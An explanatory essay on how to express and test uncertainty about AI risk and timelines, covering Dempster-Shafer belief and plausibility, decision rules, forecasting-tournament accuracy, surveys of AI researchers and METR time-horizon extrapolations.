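Another approach keeps evidence for a claim separate from evidence against it. Lohn (2026) recommends it in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He introduces it by asking how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

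At least one side in six has a star, so her "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. Lohn also gives a probability of 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. In general, if C is the evidence for a claim and N is the evidence against it, his formula for the probability is

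p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

This assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Other assumptions are just as reasonable. If each unseen side has a 1/2 chance of a star, the probability is (1 + 3 × 1/2)/6 = 5/12, or about 0.42. If she applies Laplace's rule of succession to the three sides she has seen, each unseen side has a 2/5 chance of a star, and the probability is (1 + 3 × 2/5)/6, or about 0.37. Belief and plausibility are the same in all three cases because they depend only on what she has seen.

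Lohn thinks that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophe, and that a single probability hides it. Suppose one person puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 25%. By his formula, they could agree on the evidence for catastrophe:

| Stated probability | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
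| 25% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 |

They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn acknowledges that real sceptics and worriers also seem, from their arguments, to disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. His formula also relies on a large assumption. The person in the second row has evidence on only 0.2% of the question, and reaches 25% by supposing that the other 99.8% would divide in the same proportions.

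He advises officials who ask an expert for the probability of a catastrophe to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in words, and the answers would help distinguish a 25% based on extensive evidence from one based on almost none.

### Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

The brief uses mathematics from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which has an appealing way of handling unreliable sources. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has a belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

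Now a second witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Multiplying the two reliabilities gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 that both witnesses are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one murderer. The other cases are that only the first witness is reliable (0.2), only the second is (0.15), or neither is (0.05). Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the others to add to 1, which gives beliefs of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left as ignorance. Ronald Yager's rival rule counts the impossible case's 0.6 as ignorance, which leaves beliefs of only 0.2 and 0.15.

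The choice of rule matters just as much for experts on AI. Lohn supposes that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and calculates their combined view under different assumptions:

| The remaining 85% and 80% are | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

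The same two statements can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts what they meant would remove some of this variation, but the choice of rule would remain.

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats their judgments as two separate sources of evidence against catastrophe. If the experts have read the same papers and reached different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. For two experts with no ignorance, this is the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 17%. Most people who study AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so pooling usually seems the better choice.

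The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the most famous objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the doctors disagree and scales this figure up to 1, so a diagnosis that both thought very unlikely becomes certain.

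Defenders of the rule can answer that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, and that if both are right to do so, only the tumour is left. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 1% and lowers their own to 98%, the combined belief in a tumour falls to 0.5%. The rule isn't exactly wrong, but a tiny change in the experts' numbers can move its result from 100% to 0.5%, which is a serious weakness when those numbers are rough guesses.

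Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that there are several rules with "strange and varied outcomes". He also concedes that asking analysts for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that their answers may be less accurate than probabilities because they have had less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that drew on about 370 publications, reports that probabilities still dominate in practice. It found that methods based on belief functions and similar ideas are well suited to incomplete knowledge but little used in day-to-day risk management.

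### Does acting force people to choose a number?

A common defence of single probabilities is that people have to act and any action amounts to a bet. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using one's best judgment, rather than suspending judgment, even under immense uncertainty. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objected that someone who says 0.8 only because she has to give a number may have no reason to choose 0.8.

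A small example shows how much a decision really requires. A region is deciding how to prepare for an epidemic of a virus that has never spread among people. Its total costs, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Option | Epidemic | No epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Stockpile medicine | 40 | 5 |
| Build a vaccine plant | 25 | 25 |

If the probability of an epidemic is p, the expected costs are 100p for doing nothing, 5 + 35p for the stockpile and 25 for the plant. Doing nothing is cheapest if p is below 7.7%, the stockpile is cheapest between 7.7% and 57%, and the plant is cheapest above that. Officials who are confident only that p lies between 10% and 50% can choose the stockpile without settling on a number. But if their range is 1% to 30%, it includes values that favour doing nothing and values that favour the stockpile, so they need something more. Different rules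 ask for different things:

| Rule | What it needs besides the costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | One probability, such as 5% | Do nothing |
| Least bad worst outcome | A full list of possible outcomes | Vaccine plant |
| Lowest expected cost at the worst probability in a range | A range, such as 1% to 30% | Stockpile |
| Robustness | A limit on acceptable expected cost, such as $15 million | Stockpile |

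With a single probability of 5%, the expected costs are $5 million, $6.75 million and $25 million, so the region does nothing. This rule uses the most information, but its answer is only as reliable as the 5% estimate. A probability of 8% would reverse the decision.

The worst-outcome rule needs no probabilities, because it compares only the highest possible costs of $100 million, $40 million and $25 million. It would select the plant even if the chance of an epidemic were one in a billion. It also depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. If the list included an accident at the plant costing $150 million, the rule would select the stockpile instead, however improbable the accident was.

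Using the worst probability in a range is less extreme. At 30%, the expected costs are $30 million, $15.5 million and $25 million. Only the top of the range matters in this example, so officials would build the plant if they raised it from 30% to 60% and do nothing if they lowered it to 7%. If the evidence doesn't determine the top of the range, the decision depends on someone's judgment about that number.

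Under a robustness rule, officials work out how high the probability could be before each option becomes unacceptable. If the region can tolerate an expected cost of $15 million, doing nothing is acceptable up to a probability of 15% and the stockpile up to about 29%, while the plant is never acceptable. The stockpile therefore leaves the most room for error. Methods such as info-gap theory and robust decision making apply the same idea to models with many uncertain quantities. Officials don't have to state a probability, but they do have to set a cost limit, and the choice depends on it. The rule favours doing nothing if the limit is $6 million and the plant if it is $30 million.

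An official who declines to give any probability or range can therefore still decide. She will have to rely on a list of outcomes or a cost limit, and her critics can question those as readily as they would have questioned her 5%.

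## What forecasting records show over months, years and decades

Forecasters who assign single probabilities to world events have built a long record, most of it for events a few months away. The best-known part comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. The project competed in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring in 2011. IARPA asked, for example, who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The agency did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models.

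*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions. Untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.189 (always saying 50% gives 0.25), while trained people working in teams averaged 0.136. The organisers had assigned teams and training at random, and the training lasted only about an hour. Each year they named the top 2% superforecasters. This group averaged 0.093 and generally stayed ahead in later years, which wouldn't have happened if its members had only been lucky.

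The project won the competition by averaging many people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with good records, and moving the result further from 50%. The last step makes sense if people hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

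EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### How fine a distinction carries information

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Replacing the number with a phrase lost information only if the 30% estimate was more informative than the phrase.

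Friedman and colleagues tested this on the project's forecasts. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and rescored them. With three equal bands, for instance, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If people's finer distinctions are noise, rounding shouldn't worsen the scores, and it could improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The table gives the increase in the Brier score on the median question.

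| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bands, narrow near 0 and 100% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

The first row uses the bands in *ICD 203*, the directive for American intelligence analysts, and loses little because the bands at the ends are narrow. A three-band scale corresponds roughly to low, medium and high confidence, and a two-band scale to phrases such as "we judge that".

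The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as high but still very small.

For superforecasters, precision mattered most near the ends of the scale. Rounding their forecasts below about 14% to the midpoint of that band made their median score 32% worse, while rounding those near 50% made it only 1% worse. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts made the mean Brier score 3.4% worse, but slightly improved the median Brier score and improved both the mean and median log scores. So an ordinary volunteer's distinction between 1% and 7% deserved little trust, even on questions that resolved within months.

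Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters, so their bands were about nine percentage points wide. For an otherwise average forecaster, the regressions imply only three or four bands. These numbers are minimums, since a longer record can reveal smaller losses. Training and teamwork raised the number, but education, numeracy and tests of reasoning style hardly predicted it after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

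This is good evidence that "65%" can mean something different from "likely", and it answers the blanket objection that world politics is too complex for numbers. It doesn't show that every decimal place is meaningful. The average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. Rounding made forecasts less accurate at both the shorter and longer horizons in the project, but nearly all of these were under a year.

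### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

In a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser describes an unpublished chart of the project's accuracy at different horizons. The chart shows discrimination, which is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as guessing. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

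Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. It is weak evidence for such a decline, because most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. The questions that stayed open for a year may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

He also searched for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that he could learn little from either. Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they would have to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

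Even a clear, checkable forecast may reveal little about skill. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. It came with no probability or margin of error, so nobody can say whether a miss of 10 should count against it. Judging skill also requires knowing how close someone could have got by extending the existing trend, and old studies rarely include that comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the organisers of the most prominent exercises never went back to check their forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

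### Twenty-five-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had avoided most of these problems in an earlier project. In the 1980s and 1990s he collected probabilities from experts on precisely worded political questions, and in 2015 he wrote that their accuracy had declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Some of those experts had also made forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which could be checked in 2022.

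In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates (mostly countries) would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as specialists if they said the subject was a large part of their professional work. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and nine specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

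The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that always states the share of cases in which a change occurred.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Always stating that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
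| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual number of changes, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Both groups still beat it on both subjects at 10 and 25 years, and the nuclear specialists beat it by a wide margin. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists came from resolution, which was 0.046 compared with 0.023. On borders, the specialists had no advantage over the generalists at any horizon.

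The nuclear specialists did better than the generalists because they gave higher probabilities to the countries that later tested weapons and lower probabilities to most of those that didn't. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all later tested weapons, probabilities between 71% and 75% over 25 years, while the generalists gave them between 51% and 54%. Among the countries that didn't, the specialists gave Taiwan 1%, compared with the generalists' 7%, and Iraq 37%, compared with 49%. The specialists' largest error was for Iran, at 52%.

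Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, adopt political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs particular technology to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders need a reason to accept the costs. Borders change in many more ways, and someone who understands separatism in Spain may know little about Sudan. The nuclear specialists' discrimination score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the score for borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

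The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They had few forecasters and a crude measure of expertise. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to report a 4% risk as zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had "a sporting chance", and they describe the period as placid.

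The specialists' success in identifying new nuclear powers rests on three countries, two of which, India and Pakistan, held their tests in the same month. The reported significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, although the same countries appear repeatedly, so it overstates the evidence for the specialists' advantage. However, the advantage remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had obtained a bomb.

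Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the accuracy curves and projected that the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years. But that forecast is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who had said 0% for every country would have scored 0.12 over 25 years, less than half the constant forecast's score. The study does show that some people's probabilities for some political events carried information 25 years ahead, which many sceptics had thought impossible.

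### Nuclear war and a single run of history

The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better than the generalists. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the probability of 25 years without nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The peaceful outcome is therefore only about 3.6 times as likely under the tiny risk as under the 5% risk.

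At 50 and 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same forecasts. The specialists did better on proliferation as well, which is a natural reason to trust their forecasts for the rest of the century more, but their better record doesn't help anyone choose between 40% and 42%.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century. The organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the most accurate short-range forecasters held distinctive views on long-range risks.

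By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
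| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes all depended heavily on how fast large language models improved, so they are closer to one independent outcome than to four. Multiplying these probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, which overstates the evidence. Even so, 2.3% was a poor forecast of something that happened three years later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of more recent progress and again found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

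The specialists were less successful on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have seemed accurate about AI but too optimistic about hydrogen.

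Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Still, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

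The simple methods had an advantage because many of these questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. These methods would do badly at a turning point. Still, a forecaster who claims to foresee departures from the trend needs a record of doing so, and most participants didn't have one.

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Skill at forecasting the next three years may be irrelevant to forecasting the next eighty. Or there may be a real relationship that noise in the scores hid by pushing the correlation toward zero, since 38 questions, some of them closely related, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. In either case, the scores so far give little reason to prefer one side's view of extinction risk. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

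### Have AI forecasters found predictability that people missed?

As with the reposts on Twitter, human errors alone can't show how much of an outcome was unpredictable. If AI systems forecast much better than people from the same information, then some of the uncertainty people had attributed to chance came from their own ignorance.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and on market questions, taken from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters'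 median on market questions.

The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, however, and the organisers use a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with how superforecasters performed at one point in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

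Direct contests, like ForecastBench, show AI systems catching up with human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a draw. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that AI systems could compete, though he now works with a company that builds one.

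AI systems have therefore caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions, but matching them doesn't show that more can be predicted than before. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, between ForecastBench entrants and the market price. On market questions, each entrant is given the current price and could match the market by copying it. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat it after a correction for the number of entrants tested.

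One explanation is that market prices are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. Another is that traders and AI systems draw on the same public information and miss the same things. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well people and 19 language models could predict which new technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It used 30 projects that were still raising money in autumn 2025, and gave people and models the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Each of 346 managers judged a share of the same pairs, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were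 known, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that the forecast explains. This is about 55% for the best model, 20% for the best investor and 4% for the managers. The summaries contained a good deal of information that the managers didn't use, so a researcher who had tested only the managers might have wrongly concluded that success on Kickstarter was almost entirely luck.

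Thirty projects is a small sample, and the best of 19 models probably had some luck. The gap between it and the best investor falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), though the gap with the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each manager saw only three pairs, and another language model had written the summaries, which may have favored the models. But several models had correlations above 0.6, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model.

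The finding applies to fundraising campaigns that end within weeks. ForecastBench likewise ranks a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. AI systems reached this level too recently for anyone to have scored their forecasts over five years, let alone 25. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how far AI systems' success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

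## Probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI

IARPA worded its tournament questions so that someone could later judge whether each event had happened. Such questions are hard to write for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters therefore mostly give dates for narrower events, and the date depends heavily on which event they choose.

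### What would count as arrival

| Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
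| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |

The first three definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for a scenario called AI 2027. The last two come from a large survey of AI researchers.

Even definitions of automating the same job can differ a great deal. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a "superhuman coder" instead of an automated coder. This definition requires that a company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company might prefer AI to its engineers long before AI meets this definition.

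None of these events is transformative AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society. An AI company could automate its own research years before hospitals and courts change much. Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates, but people with similar training in the same organisation still often disagree when looking at the same data.

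### What surveys of researchers measure

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared two years later, in October 2025. The researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence collectively gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while those asked about full automation of labour gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

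These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires economic deployment. But the survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, so deployment can't explain the gap unless many respondents ignored the instruction. Perhaps people who read "every task" imagine a powerful machine, while people who read "every occupation" think of surgeons and plumbers and find it hard to picture machines replacing them all.

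Respondents also gave different dates depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year by which it would reach a given probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The framing of the question therefore affected the date about as much as a year of unusually important news did, and the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations affected it about five times as much.

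The survey's sample is large enough to measure fairly well what researchers say. Surveying ten times as many people would reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the questions' wording, just as repeated weighing doesn't correct a scale that reads 5 grams too heavy. The respondents' judgments about AI remain untested, and experts in building AI systems may not be skilled at forecasting them.

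The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to create such a test. More than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists regularly answer new questions, many of which resolve within a few years. In the first results, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, was 28%. The average expert also gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the industrial revolution. This last outcome is close to the definition of transformative AI, but people could disagree for decades about whether it had happened.

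### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements for forecasting AI progress from trends. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

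Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If that continues, the date on which they reach some threshold is

starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Two of the inputs, the current horizon and the doubling time, come from measurements. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a longer-run figure of about 196 days. Nobody has measured the threshold, such as the horizon at which AI could replace a company's software engineers, because no company has yet chosen to replace its engineers with AI.

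Suppose the threshold is a year of human work, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to double log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4 times, which takes 952 days at the faster rate and ends in September 2028. Other choices give other dates:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
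| Three years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | April 2029 | November 2030 |
| A hundred years (200,000 hours) | 14.0 | January 2031 | August 2033 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 129-day figure is 104 to 158 days. With a threshold of one year, that range shifts the date by only about 13 months, from March 2028 to April 2029. Raising the threshold from a month to a century delays the date by 3.6 years at the faster rate and 5.5 years at the slower one. A forecaster who reports only the statistical interval therefore leaves out the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of threshold.

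Someone could choose a month, at one end of the table, because engineers divide most large projects into pieces that take less than that, or a century, at the other end, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR warns that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that they resemble what a new hire could do with little background knowledge more than what an experienced employee does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, concede that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

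The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the faster doubling rate, moving from one end of that interval to the other shifts every forecast date by about 15 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the forecast dates by about five months.

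Requiring more reliable AI has a larger effect. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If that ratio holds, someone who requires 80% success at each task length has to wait another 2.5 doublings, or about ten months. METR uses a logistic curve, which has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

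where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. Its 99% horizon would then be about half a minute, and requiring 99% success would delay the date by almost three years. METR considers its data too thin to measure such high reliability, so this calculation mostly shows how much depends on the shape of the curve.

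Even with perfect measurements, each doubling of the time horizon might not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to linear, so the assumption may work better for today's models than for earlier ones.

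### When the trend and the measuring instrument fail

Forecasters also disagree about which trend to extend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis, forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies already devote a large share of their computing power to the training method behind the recent gains. Forecasters who accept the same measurements can therefore choose different rows and columns of the table.

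Cotra, who works at METR, made a careful forecast of this kind in January 2026. The trend implied a horizon a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

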